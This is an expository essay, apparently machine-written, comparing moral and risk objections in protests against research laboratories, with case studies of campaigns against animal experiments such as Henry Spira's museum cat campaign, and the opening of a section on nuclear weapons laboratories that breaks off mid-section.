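# Moral and risk arguments in protests against research laboratories

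## Two kinds of objection to research

People have protested against research laboratories since the 1870s, when campaigners in Britain tried to stop experiments on live animals. In the twentieth century others marched against the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, kept vigil outside a germ-warfare centre, and fought a plan to splice genes in a university building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2023 small groups have stood outside the offices of companies that build artificial intelligence. Some of these protesters think the research is wrong however carefully the staff carry it out. Others would accept it if they were sure nothing would go wrong. Better safeguards may satisfy the second group, but they don't address the first group's objection. It is harder to establish whether this difference also affects who joins a protest, who resigns from a laboratory and which laws change.

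Sociologists use the word *framing* for the way a campaign defines what is wrong, who is responsible and what to do about it. Opponents of a weapons laboratory can say that its bombs will kill civilians, or that plutonium from the site will get into the neighbours' water. Both arguments may be meant to close the laboratory. Pallotta (2005) explains in *Becoming an Animal Rights Activist* that organisers try to bring their frame into line with what a possible recruit already believes, until they both define the situation in the same way.

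### The safety test

Most objections to research fall into two kinds, depending on whether the protesters would stop if somebody proved the laboratory safe. "Safe" here means that nothing will happen that the researchers do not intend. Without this narrow meaning, an opponent of animal experiments could fairly reply that no laboratory is safe for the monkey. Protesters who would continue have a *moral objection*, the claim that the research is wrong in itself, even if nothing goes wrong in the laboratory. Those who would stop have a *risk objection*, the claim that the research may cause an accident or a catastrophe.

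Killing a monkey in a drug trial is part of the plan, so better ventilation does not answer the objection to it. The escape of a virus through the ventilation is different because nobody intends it. Misuse is harder to classify. If a laboratory publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus and a terrorist follows them, nothing has leaked and nobody on the staff meant any harm. The objection is still about risk, since the objectors would drop it if they knew that no one would ever misuse the result. But better filters will not satisfy them, and it is much harder to say what would prove the research safe.

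One technology can attract both objections. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) discusses recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. He distinguishes the worry that a lethal bug might escape from the laboratory from the question of what it means to take direct control of human evolution. Perfect containment would remove the worry but leave the question unanswered. Winner feared that early talk about escapes would set the terms of debate for decades, so that regulators would approve any new genetic design for which nobody could show a substantial, quantifiable risk.

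Moral objections divide again, according to whether a large enough benefit would change the objector's mind. An objection is *categorical* if no benefit could outweigh the wrong, and *proportional* if the complaint is that the harm is too great for the benefit gained. Both kinds appear in *The Animal Rights Crusade* (Jasper and Nelkin, 1992), which sorts animal organisations into three groups. "Welfarists" accept most experiments but want less suffering in them. "Pragmatists" accept the use of animals when the benefits are likely to outweigh the suffering, so their objection is proportional. "Fundamentalists", the most militant group, include People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA). Pallotta describes the goal of the animal rights movement proper as abolition, which activists sum up as empty cages rather than bigger ones.

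Pallotta traces the American movement to Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer is a utilitarian who argues that an animal's suffering should count as much as similar human suffering. By that principle, an experiment could in theory be right if it prevented enough suffering. Many people who took up the cause after reading him would not accept such an experiment even in theory.

There is also an *objection to imposed risk*, the claim that it is wrong to expose people to a serious danger they have not accepted. It combines a moral claim with a risk claim. A neighbour can agree with the laboratory that the odds are tiny and still object that nobody asked them. Complete safety or consent would end the complaint, but small odds or a long list of benefits would not. A town can vote to accept a danger that stops at the town line, but no institution can accept a danger on behalf of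 everyone alive.

| Objection | What the protesters say is wrong | Does proof of safety end it? | What else could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | The research itself | No | Only an end to the research |
| Proportional | Too much harm for the benefit | No | Less harm or more benefit |
| Risk | A possible accident or catastrophe | Yes | Odds low enough for the benefit |
| Imposed risk | Danger without consent | Yes | Consent from the people exposed |

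### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a virus laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill 500 people. Its expected harm is 500 ÷ 1,000, or half a death a year. If new filters cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls to 0.005 deaths a year, or an average of one death every two centuries. If the research saves two lives a year, an ordinary risk objector then has very little reason to oppose it.

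Suppose the same laboratory also kills 2,000 mice a year in its experiments. That harm is certain with or without the new filters. A proportional objector might accept the research if the staff used cell cultures for most of the work and killed only 200 mice, or if the research began to save 200 people a year instead of two. A categorical objector would have as much reason to protest over 200 mice as over 2,000.

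If the worst case is the death of everyone, about 8 billion people, even a chance of 1 in 10,000, which most people would consider low, gives an expected harm of 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 800,000 deaths. A hundredfold improvement in safety, the same as the filters achieved, still leaves 8,000. To get down to the virus laboratory's original expected harm of half a death, the chance would have to be 1 in 16 billion. No safety record can establish a chance that low. Fifty years without an accident rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 6 per cent. Any lower estimate has to rely on reasoning about how an accident could happen, and the chance that this reasoning contains a mistake is surely higher than 1 in 16 billion. Safeguards could therefore answer a risk objection on this scale in principle but hardly ever in practice, so the people who hold it can look as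 immovable as the categorical objectors, though for a different reason.

There are reasons to distrust this expected-harm calculation. The figure of 800,000 deaths is an average of two outcomes, one in which nobody dies and one in which everybody does, and a person may reasonably refuse to treat that gamble like a steady death toll. Anyone can also make up a small probability and multiply it by 8 billion, including the research's defenders. If they claim a 1 in 5,000 chance that their work will prevent a plague of the same size, they can cite 1.6 million expected lives saved, and the objector then has to argue about whose guess is better.

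### Winner's case against talking about "risk"

Winner thought that many critics lose the argument by agreeing to weigh harms against benefits in this way. Much of his case concerns the difference between the words "hazard" and "risk". People who call something a hazard, he argues, assume that adequate evidence will show the danger fairly easily and that reasonable people will then agree on the remedy. His example is a deep open pit beside the path that children take to school. The responsible party fills the pit or fences it. Investors, gamblers and football teams use "risk" for a chance of harm they accept in the hope of gain. Critics who adopt that word concede two things they may not believe: that the practice brings some good against which to judge the harm, and that they themselves receive a share of that good.

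The delays then begin with scientists, who want to be certain about cause and effect. The practice continues while they investigate. Winner cites a study of people who lived near Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. The geneticist who conducted it concluded that the chemicals might be responsible for much of the chromosome damage he saw, but urged caution because he had no control group. Economists want to know what a remedy would cost. Psychologists point out that people judge odds badly, and someone soon asks why a person who drives a car should be afraid of a nuclear reactor.

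The same retort applies to the research with the 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, which gives each person about the same chance of dying as an American has of dying on the roads in a year. But drivers choose to drive, and road deaths do not all happen at once. Winner, however, finds the usual distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks largely misleading, because the word "risk" already suggests that someone accepted the danger willingly. He thinks the neighbour whom nobody asked would do better to speak of a danger or a threat. He concludes that the risk debate is "one that certain kinds of social interests can expect to lose" just by entering it.

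Winner's argument may apply less well to laboratories, because it relies heavily on the history of industrial pollution. Industrial polluters had decades of practice behind them, and past pollution became the standard for what is acceptable, so the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted a change, whereas a new line of research has no such history. Winner himself thought "risk" an accurate word for the early worries about recombinant DNA, where the uncertainty was great. He also supports his argument with reasoning and examples rather than a count of disputes won and lost.

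Winner's point about weighing applies better here, and to more people than he had in mind. Proportional moral objectors accept weighing harms against benefits as fully as any risk objector does, and a laboratory can answer them by promising a cure. Categorical objectors do not accept this weighing, and neither do people who object to imposed risk, at least until someone asks for their consent.

Winner concedes to the other side that "alarms about particular hazards will engage the public's imagination" where broader criticism fails, a lesson he draws from the experience of Upton Sinclair and later activists. Sinclair, a socialist, wrote dozens of books on the evils of capitalism, and the one that changed the law was *The Jungle* (1906), which described the filth in the Chicago stockyards. Winner adds that activists know such alarms are more effective and often raise one about health in order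 to get a hearing for a complaint about power.

That is a reason to be specific, but not obviously a reason to prefer risk objections to moral ones. A moral objection based on a photograph of one injured monkey is as specific as a risk objection based on a tin of bad meat.

### Strangers and friends

Pictures of that kind matter in the best-known comparison of a moral protest with a risk protest. In *Recruiting Strangers and Friends*, Jasper and Poulsen (1995) doubted that people join movements only because they already know a member, which was how sociologists had mostly explained recruitment. They surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters about what had brought them in. Fewer of the animal rights protesters rated family, friends or earlier activism as reasons for taking part, while the anti-nuclear protesters had more often come through people they knew. Many of the animal rights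 protesters had come as strangers, after what Jasper and Poulsen call a *moral shock*, an event or image so disturbing that it moves people to protest even when no friend recruits them.

Jasper and Poulsen argue that the most effective shocks come from "condensing symbols", words or pictures that pack a whole argument and its emotion into one impression. They thought these symbols work on people who already have the feelings, so a stranger who joins must already care deeply about animals. Pallotta disagrees in part, and describes the animal rights recruits she interviewed as going through something closer to conversion. In *A Month of Vegan Research*, the sociologist Corey Wrenn (2013) recalls seeing a butcher's shop hung with pigs' heads on a television cooking show when she was 13 and living in a rural Appalachian town where she knew no vegans. She gave up meat immediately and soon wrote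 to PETA. She also warns that shocks are less reliable than they look, and less effective where talk of humane meat is common.

The surveys do not establish that moral objections attract strangers while risk objections spread among friends, because the two movements differed in more than their framing. Pallotta reports from the same paper that the anti-nuclear organisers could call on a large subculture of people who had already been active in other protests. A risk protest without such a subculture might also have to recruit strangers. Surveys of protesters also leave out everyone who felt the shock but stayed at home.

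Shocks feature in campaigns about risk as well as moral ones. After the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, residents near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California marched from a cinema to the power company's office, according to Swarthmore College's database of nonviolent campaigns. They carried a casket, a highly condensed symbol.

Later research narrows this contrast. *Lonely in the masses* (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2007) used surveys of more than 8,000 protesters at sixteen demonstrations, in several countries and on several issues. At every demonstration, a considerable number of people had come alone or only with a partner or family, and they were more preoccupied with the grievance than other protesters were. Unattached protesters are therefore not unique to animal rights. Personal ties also matter within animal rights. *Earthling ties and moral cries*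 (Koop-Monteiro, 2025) drew on more than 800 surveys and 42 interviews with activists, and found that ties to people in direct-action groups made costly and legally risky acts, such as trespass or blocking traffic, more likely. Shocks continued to affect activists long after they had joined, leading some to renew their commitment and others to become overloaded and drop out. These results are compatible with Jasper and Poulsen's, because the survey finding about ties concerns who takes greater risks, not who turns up for the first time, and the interviews showed that shocks played a part in recruitment too. A shock may be enough to recruit a stranger, but it seems a poor substitute for ties to other activists when protest becomes legally risky.

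### Three outcomes, and the trouble with crediting them to framing

Recruits are a means. What a protest wins shows up in public support, employee defections and policy change.

*Public support* is the share of people outside the campaign who agree with its demand, as measured by a poll or vote. It differs from turnout. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema found that in the Netherlands in the 1980s, the great majority of the public shared the peace movement's ideals but very few took part in it. An *employee defection* is a worker's resignation, refusal of a task or public dissent over the research. A *policy change* is a binding decision by an institution or government to stop, pause, move or regulate research. This includes a binding *moratorium*, which is a temporary halt to a defined kind of research, but not a statement of concern.

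Even if risk-framed campaigns won more policy changes than moral ones, that would not show that the framing was the cause, because sensible organisers choose the framing they expect to work. For example, if they talk about danger mainly where a laboratory has already had a leak, the leak itself may explain the policy changes.

Most campaigns also use more than one framing, because most movements contain more than one opinion. *An Attitude Survey of Animal Rights Activists* covered 402 people at a single rally in Washington. Nearly half thought animal research should not be the movement's main concern, and they disagreed considerably about breaking into laboratories. If a government tightens its rules after a rally like that, it is unclear which argument influenced it. Demands also vary with the framing. Jasper and Nelkin report that the pragmatists achieved many of their goals through negotiation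 and legislation, but pragmatists ask for less than abolitionists do, which makes their demands easier to grant.

The strength of the target also matters, and Jasper and Poulsen examined it in a 1993 study of three campaigns against animal experiments. A cosmetics company can drop an animal test and go on selling lipstick, but a weapons laboratory can't stop designing weapons and remain a weapons laboratory. Even against similar targets, how activists behave may matter as much as what they argue. In *The poet and the engineer*, a Times Higher Education reviewer attributes the activist Henry Spira's unusual success with firms such as Revlon and Avon to his refusal to demonise their scientists. He treated them as ordinary people who would reduce animal suffering if they could do it without seriously damaging their employers. He could have treated them the same way while making a different argument.

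Events outside a campaign can matter more than its arguments. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In April about 25,000 people attended a rally in San Francisco against the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. California's governor called for a moratorium on construction, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused licensing across the country for three months. The accident would probably have disrupted the commission's usual work even without the rally, so the pause is weak evidence that protests based on risk succeed.

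Experimenters can avoid the problem of choice by randomly assigning people to see one message or the other, but this works for studying opinions and hardly at all for resignations or laws. For those, it is more useful to study disputes in which people used both moral and risk arguments against the same laboratory at about the same time, because at least the strength of the target is then the same.

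## Campaigns against animal experiments

Few campaigns against animal experiments combine moral and risk arguments, because a laboratory that experiments on cats, for example, poses little danger to its neighbours. The campaigns do allow a comparison between categorical and proportional objections. In 1976 protesters of both kinds picketed the same museum in New York, and the research they opposed ended.

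### The cats at the museum

Lester Aronson, a curator at the American Museum of Natural History, and his assistant Madeline Cooper had been operating on cats for about fifteen years to see how the surgery changed their sexual behaviour. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, paid for most of the work. In *Animal Rights*, a report for the journal *Science*, Nicholas Wade (1976) put the procedures in the grant applications into plain language. The researchers planned to deafen the cats, blind them, destroy their sense of smell, remove parts of their brains, cut the nerves in the penis and castrate them. They never blinded or deafened the cats.

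Henry Spira, who led the campaign, taught at a New York high school and had been a merchant seaman, a union reformer and a civil rights marcher. In *Fighting to Win* (1985), he wrote that a course Peter Singer taught in 1974 had helped convince him that harming animals was wrong. But he thought the existing animal societies were getting nowhere. They had been demanding total abolition, he wrote, while the number of animals in American laboratories rose from a few thousand to more than 70 million. He wanted a small fight he could win and then use as a stepping stone to larger ones.

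He came across the cat study in 1975, in a leaflet from a group called United Action for Animals. The museum was a few blocks from his home, so volunteers could picket it without travelling far. More important to him, he "merely had to describe" the issue to put his opponents on the defensive. Wade thinks the museum was also an easy target because most people had no idea it experimented on animals, the animals were household pets, and the study was about sex, a subject on which people have opinions without any scientific training.

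Spira spent a year preparing. Under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, he asked for every proposal and progress report on the project. The investigation cost him 62 cents. The records were a great advantage because the most shocking descriptions in the campaign's leaflets came from the scientists' own applications. Museum officials refused to meet him, so he published an exposé in *Our Town*, a Manhattan weekly. The protests began in June 1976 and, by his account, continued every weekend for eighteen months.

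The campaigners also had unusual access to the press. The president of Friends of Animals was a columnist and broadcaster, and the head of the Vivisection Investigation League had a daily radio show. Friends of Animals bought a full page in the *New York Post* to accuse the museum of torturing cats and kittens in "crude, absurd sex experiments". Wade reported that the museum received bomb threats in the first summer, along with 400 letters of protest in June, 650 in July and about 1,500 in August. About 30 members of Congress asked about the study because their constituents had complained. But only about 60 people had cancelled their memberships, and one benefactress had cut the museum out of her will.

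### Cruelty, waste and taxes

According to Wade, the campaigners charged that the museum kept the cats inhumanely, that the experiments were cruel, and that they were unlikely to produce important knowledge. He dismissed the complaint about housing because numerous outside inspections had found nothing wrong. He was less sure about cruelty, because a person's answer may depend on how valuable the experiment seems. The dispute therefore depended largely on whether the experiments were useful.

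Wade used the Science Citation Index to check how often other scientists had cited the research. NIH had spent $412,143 on the project over 15 years, and Aronson and his colleagues had published 21 articles on the cats since 1962. Between 1965 and March 1976, nobody cited 14 of them. The other seven averaged 5.6 citations each, or about 39 in total over eleven years. About half of all scientific papers are never cited, so the project's uncited share of two-thirds was worse than usual but not extreme.

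The test was also crude. Aronson replied that most researchers on reproduction worked with rats and read only about rats. *The great cat mutilation* (Pettit, 2017), a history of the dispute, recounts that Eugene Garfield, who had invented the index, accused Wade of using it sloppily. Fields differ in size, and Aronson did reasonably well by the standards of his own small field. But Garfield also thought Aronson might have avoided the trouble by doing more to promote his work to the rat researchers and the public.

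NIH's expert reviewers had recommended the cat project four times, but their instructions were to judge only scientific merit. Wade found no formal step at which anyone weighed the value of an experiment against the interests of the animals, though the reviewers sometimes turned down a proposal that was both harsh and trivial. One applicant, for example, tried three or four times to get money to blind infant monkeys and study how well their mothers looked after them.

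Spira wanted somebody to publicly weigh the pain of the experiments against their benefits. Pettit reports that historians usually credit him with asking how much pain the experiments caused for how much gain, which is a proportional objection. Spira himself answered that there was no gain. In *Our Town* he wrote that the issue was scientists getting grants, not medical breakthroughs or a choice between the suffering of animals and of people. If the benefit is zero, nobody has to decide how large a benefit would have been enough, so both people who accepted most animal research and people who wanted to ban all of it could oppose this study.

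That probably held the coalition together better than shared ethics could have. Wade describes the groups as bitterly jealous of one another, and one stopped demonstrating because more aggressive groups had made its demonstrations disorderly. They also disagreed about what would satisfy them. Spira was not a complete antivivisectionist, but the steering committee he formed with a newspaper editor and a radio host wanted to close the museum's whole department of animal behaviour. Eleanor Seiling of United Action for Animals, whose bulletin had first drawn attention to the study, thought the "vendetta" against Aronson futile. She said he was no different from thousands of other scientists, and she wanted to change the system.

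Complaints about public spending widened the campaign's appeal further. One placard read "Sadists Play – Our Taxes Pay", and a demonstrator, Barbara Nixon, told a reporter, "Some people may not care about animals, but it's our money." Pettit connects these complaints with the recession that had begun in 1973 and with the Golden Fleece Awards for wasteful public spending, which Senator William Proxmire started in 1975. The first award went to the National Science Foundation for funding research on love. Taken alone, the complaint about taxes applied only to public funding, and would not have ruled out the same surgery on cats if a private donor had paid for it.

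Some of the campaign made no attempt to weigh the animals' pain against the gains from research. On other placards, protesters wrote "Castrate the Scientists" and asked what Aronson's psychiatrist thought of his experiments. Spira later said it was a mistake to claim that researchers enjoy torturing animals, but Pettit points out that such claims featured prominently outside the museum. In May 1977 the Millennium Guild ran a full-page advertisement centred on a cat in a blinding machine, seven months after Wade had reported that nobody had blinded the museum's cats. The question about pain and gain made the campaign respectable, but outrage may have drawn more people to the protests.

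### How the research ended

The museum defended itself badly. Its director, Thomas Nicholson, first claimed the "freedom to study whatever it chooses without regard to its demonstrable practical value", a poor reply to people complaining of waste. The museum later argued that the study related closely to human problems, but Wade found that aim in only the latest grant application. At first the museum would not let Aronson talk to reporters or let them see his laboratory. When reporters were let in, they found healthy, playful cats, but even the *New York Times* implied that someone had cleaned the laboratory the night before. The museum also denied having a soundproof room, although the grant applications described one. The room's actual purpose was to keep outside noise from disturbing the experiment. When NIH asked for a review of animal care, the museum assigned it to a group that included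 Aronson, Cooper and the project's vet.

Ed Koch, then a New York congressman, toured the laboratory and put his conversation with one of the researchers into the *Congressional Record*. She told him that a brain-damaged male cat, left in a room with a female cat and a female rabbit, would mount the rabbit. Koch asked how the rabbit felt about this and what the researchers had gained from the finding, but received no answer to either question. When he asked what the work had cost the government, she said $435,000. Koch wrote to the health secretary that such experiments recalled the barbarities of the Nazis. But he told Congress that the cats looked clean and did not seem to be in pain, and most of his questions concerned what the money had bought. Spira says that 120 members of Congress then joined Koch in questioning NIH about the grant.

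Accounts of how the experiments ended differ. According to Spira, NIH stopped the funding and the museum dismantled the laboratories by December 1977. Pettit writes that Aronson did not apply to renew his grant and retired, and that the museum soon dissolved his department, which had long been in trouble. Aronson was 66, and Wade had reported in 1976 that Aronson was planning to retire. The campaign very likely made the experiments end sooner and may have prevented anyone from taking over the work. Still, it stopped one project near the end of its leader's career. Spira estimated that the experiments had involved about sixty cats.

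The campaign's reputation grew much larger than that. Feder's (1998) *New York Times* obituary, *Henry Spira, 71, Animal Rights Crusader*, recalls that activists hailed the campaign as the first in more than a century to end any animal testing. It is harder to say how many New Yorkers agreed with them, because letters measure turnout rather than public support. The best evidence is the museum's annual report for 1977, in which Nicholson counted more than 8,000 letters and conceded that the people questioning the research were "by no means limited" to antivivisectionists.

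### The campaign that failed

Jasper and Poulsen (1993), in *Fighting Back*, compared the museum with two later targets, Cornell University in 1987–88 and New York University (NYU) in 1988–89. The Pennsylvania group Trans-Species Unlimited led both later campaigns. At Cornell it opposed the pharmacologist Michiko Okamoto, who had a three-year federal grant of $530,000 for drug-addiction experiments on cats. The university made her return the money, as the Los Angeles Times' *Medical Field Defends Use of Animals in Lab* reported in April 1989. At NYU the group opposed Ronald Wood, a psychologist who used rats and eight macaque monkeys to study the effects of inhaling crack cocaine and toluene, a solvent found in glue. Wood kept his grant and his university's support.

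Jasper and Poulsen attribute the results mainly to the targets. Some institutions are vulnerable before a protest begins, because they do something unpopular or because their own staff are divided. Some then blunder, as the museum did when it shut reporters out. Whether they blunder depends partly on countermobilization, the organising that a movement's opponents do in response to it. Scientists who have watched a colleague lose a grant can help the next university prepare for protests. Jasper and Poulsen conclude that a movement may win less often as it becomes larger and more visible, because its growth also alarms its opponents.

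The Los Angeles Times' report supports this unusually well. On the day before a march against Wood, medical school deans, patients' groups and the American Medical Association held a press conference at NYU to defend him. The health secretary and the national drug policy director sent statements of support. Officials said openly that they were backing Wood because Cornell had given in, so the participants themselves explained their countermobilization as the sociologists do. The defenders had also learned from the activists' photographs, and presented a 12-year-old girl in a pink dress who had endured years of pain and seizures until a surgeon who studied pressure on the brain in cats operated on her.

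Regina Gavin, the spokeswoman for Trans-Species, called Wood's research at NYU a "total waste of taxpayers' money as well as ethically wrong". Campaigners had made almost the same case against the museum, but it failed against NYU. An argument that research does too little good to justify the harm depends on the facts as well as the wording. The museum had to defend a study of brain-damaged cats mounting rabbits. NYU was defending research on crack at a time of national alarm about the drug, so it was much harder to persuade people that the work had no benefit. Framing therefore explains less of why the two campaigns ended differently.

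However, Okamoto's work also concerned addiction, and she lost. She experimented on cats, and her supporters had not yet organised. There were only three campaigns, and any two of them differed in several ways, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. A categorical argument would not have depended on the value of Wood's results, but nothing in the three cases suggests that it would have won.

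Gavin also said that animal research was "dangerous to mankind", because results from animals can mislead doctors about people. This was the closest the campaign came to a risk objection. She added that medicine had been progressing well centuries ago, before anyone used animals. Protesters at Yale that September had a better version of the argument from waste. The Los Angeles Times' *Amid Protest, Yale Defends Role of Animal Research in War on Drugs* reported their claim that the money would do more good in treatment and prevention. Their argument holds even if the research is useful, as long as something else would be more useful.

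Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a British campaign that ran from 1999 to 2014, relied more on financial pressure than on persuasion, targeting the shareholders, banks and suppliers of the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) reports that more than 250 companies cut their ties and that Huntingdon was reportedly hours from bankruptcy in 2001 when the Bank of England stepped in. HSBC and Merrill Lynch were among the firms that left, according to Faunalytics' *Learning From A Landmark Animal Rights Campaign*, but there is little reason to think that the banks had changed their views on animal testing. Some activists used threats and arson, and the police response eventually destroyed the campaign.

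### Researchers who changed sides

These campaigns seldom persuaded the scientists they attacked. Pettit says that Aronson never understood his opponents' ideology. He and Cooper wrote to *Science* to reject the "quasi-moralistic claim" that animals have rights equal to those of women and minorities. Their colleague Ethel Tobach recalled decades later that both men loved cats and that Aronson had invented a cage with a shelf for the cats to sit on. A researcher who cares about his cats in this way is unlikely to recognise himself in a placard about sadists, which may be one drawback of the cruder slogans.

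Researchers targeted later were just as firm in public. Kaufman (1993), in *World Laboratory Animal Liberation Week*, reported that biomedical researchers vowed to go on using animals after a week of 36 demonstrations. Others organised against the protesters. Dalton, in *Waging War On The Animal Rights Lobby*, describes a 28-year-old Stanford biologist who was fighting the activists while trying to develop a lymphoma vaccine in mice.

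The campaigns may have had more effect on people who had not yet chosen a career. At the NYU press conference, Russell Patterson of the American Medical Association said that activists' pressure and propaganda were turning young scientists and doctors away from this research. If he was right, the campaigns kept more people out of laboratories than they caused to resign. But the Los Angeles Times' report gives no figures, and Patterson had an interest in making the threat sound serious. Avoiding the field for fear of harassment also doesn't mean agreeing with the activists' arguments.

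Some NYU employees did dissent, though five years after the march. On 16 August 1994 the primatologist Jan Moor-Jankowski resigned from the committee that oversaw animal care, in protest at how it had handled allegations that Wood's monkeys were being abused. Animal People's *Research* (1994), an item in an American newspaper for animal advocates, adds that the former head vet had also resigned and that the university had temporarily suspended Wood's work that spring. These resignations were employee defections, but Moor-Jankowski had not turned against primate research. He ran another NYU laboratory, which held 225 chimpanzees.

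The university began to dismantle his laboratory, in apparent retaliation for his dissent according to Animal People's *LEMSIP's Last Stand*, and dismissed him in 1995. He and his former deputy then sued NYU and the Department of Agriculture for $20 million. The department had meanwhile charged the medical centre with neglecting Wood's monkeys. Animal People's *Monkey wars* (1995) puts the possible fines at up to $378,000. Animal People's *Primates in Research* (1996) gives the eventual penalty as $450,000, so it may have covered other violations too.

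Neglecting the monkeys was illegal no matter how valuable the experiment was, so the department did not have to decide whether research on crack justified their suffering. That may be why a complaint about care got further than a march against the research. The complaint also demanded much less, since NYU could have satisfied it by caring for the monkeys properly.

At least two American primate researchers changed sides. Donald Barnes, a psychologist, worked for the US Air Force in Texas, where he trained monkeys to operate a flight simulator and then exposed them to radiation to see how long they could keep going. He left in 1980 and became a campaigner against animal experiments. Barnes, whom Singer quotes in later editions of *Animal Liberation*, first doubted the usefulness of the data, because he did not believe that commanders in a nuclear war would consult charts based on monkeys.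 John Gluck had trained under Harry Harlow, the psychologist known for separating infant monkeys from their mothers, and ran a primate laboratory at the University of New Mexico. He gave up the work and turned to research ethics, a change he describes in his memoir *Voracious Science and Vulnerable Animals* (2016).

Neither man seems to have left because he was picketed. Their accounts can't show how common such changes of mind are, because scientists who reconsider but continue their experiments are unlikely to publish their stories. They do suggest that doubts about an experiment's value can lead to a much broader moral objection. Barnes, for example, first questioned whether the data were useful and later came to oppose animal experiments altogether.

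### The reasons officials gave

Spira's next campaigns concerned far more animals and changed the argument. In the Draize test, technicians put a substance into a rabbit's eye to measure the damage. In April 1980 a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* asked how many rabbits Revlon blinded "for beauty's sake". Spira wanted the company to give one-hundredth of 1 per cent of its revenue to the search for a replacement. His request was easy to defend because the head of a British society that defended animal research had already named the Draize test as a good candidate for replacement. By December Revlon was negotiating seriously, and within weeks it offered Rockefeller University $250,000 a year for at least three years. Avon then paid for a centre at Johns Hopkins University.

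A working alternative changes the proportional argument. If a test on cells gives the same result as a test on rabbits, the rabbits' suffering has no benefit, and even a firm believer in animal research has no reason to insist on it. Feder credits the testing campaigns with a major part in forcing hospitals, universities and government laboratories to set up review boards, which check that researchers use alternatives where they can and do not abuse animals unnecessarily. Wade had found nothing like this in the rules in 1976. But the boards usually ask a narrower question than Spira did. They check whether a scientist needs animals for an experiment, and much less often consider whether the work is needed at all.

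When officials stop a project, they tend to give scientific reasons. In 1989 the US Army ended its funding for Michael Carey of Louisiana State University, who had spent $2.1 million shooting more than 700 cats in the head to study brain wounds. According to Animal People's *Animals in laboratories* (1994), the army acted after the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the work dubious. The television programme *60 Minutes* blamed the activists. Both explanations could be correct, since auditors are more likely to examine an experiment that has already drawn protests.

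Government research on chimpanzees ended in a similar way. In 2010 NIH planned to move nearly 200 chimpanzees from New Mexico to a laboratory in Texas, where scientists could experiment on them again. Campaigners and several senators objected, and NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether research still required the animals. In December 2011 the institute's committee concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. NIH decided in 2013 to retire all but about 50 of its chimpanzees, and in November 2015 it decided to retire the rest, by which time hardly any scientists were applying to use them.

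The committee's task was to judge whether the research was necessary, not whether it was ethical, but its judgment relied on a moral premise. It held that research on so close a relative of human beings requires a stronger justification than research on other animals. Without that premise, many experiments that were merely convenient would have passed. The scientific evidence showed that most of the research did not meet this higher standard.

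In 2022 Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals before human trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in April 2025 with a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs, and later for other drugs. It proposed to rely more on computer models and on lab-grown human cells and tissues. The agency promised safer treatments, faster approval and lower drug prices, and mentioned that the change would spare thousands of animals, including dogs and primates. The same month NIH said it would shift the research it funds towards methods based on human biology, and in July it stopped issuing calls for proposals restricted to animal studies. In December the FDA published draft guidance that would cut back long toxicity tests on monkeys for some antibodies.

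Britain published its own strategy in November 2025, after the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to work towards phasing out animal testing. The strategy aims to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026 and to reduce some drug studies on dogs and primates by 2030. Ministers spoke more openly than the Americans about preventing suffering, but they too made each step depend on a reliable alternative and presented the plan as good for science and business.

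Most of this is not policy change in the strict sense. The American law of 2022 lets companies skip animal tests but does not ban them, draft guidance is not binding, and the British dates are targets. It is also hard to say how much the protesters contributed. Laboratory-grown tissue and computer models have improved greatly since Spira's time, monkeys have become very expensive, and drug companies would want cheaper tests even without protests. The White Coat Waste Project, a campaign group founded by a Republican strategist, has adapted to these conditions. It opposes animal experiments as a misuse of taxpayers' money, much as Barbara Nixon did outside the museum.

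Officials have therefore accepted much of the proportional objection and almost none of the categorical one. Their reasons also limit what they have promised. A government that drops an animal test because a test on cells predicts poisoning better has no reason to drop the tests in which animals are still the best predictor. It also has no reason to stop basic research on how a living brain controls behaviour, because cells in a dish are a poor substitute. Aronson said he was doing this kind of research with the cats.

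## Nuclear weapons laboratories accused of immorality and of endangering neighbours

For more than forty years, campaigners have used both moral and safety arguments against the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. This case allows a closer comparison of the two kinds of argument than animal experiments do.

Another risk argument against nuclear weapons laboratories is that a new warhead may help cause a war its designers do not want. Laboratory safeguards such as thicker walls would protect neighbours from plutonium but would not reduce this risk. Many protesters feared such a war and also thought it wrong to threaten cities with destruction, and they saw little reason to separate the two views.

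### The laboratory that MIT gave up

In the late 1960s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $108 million a year from the Pentagon, more than any other American university, according to Time's *Universities*. Only $17 million paid for research on campus, and most of the rest went to two separate laboratories. Lincoln Laboratory worked on radar, including radar that could detect Viet Cong fighters through jungle leaves. The Instrumentation Laboratory, under the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for the Apollo moon flights and the Navy's submarine missiles. Its latest missile project, Poseidon, used MIRV, a system that lets one missile deliver several warheads to different targets.

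On 4 March 1969 students and professors stopped work to protest against military research. The students had wanted a strike, but according to a book review on the history website Bunk, faculty members persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection instead, which made the event much less threatening. Still, in April the students' group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee, demanded a moratorium on all research related to tactical and strategic weapons. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), the laboratory's own anniversary history, reports that the group concentrated on MIRV because it expected the system to speed up the arms race.

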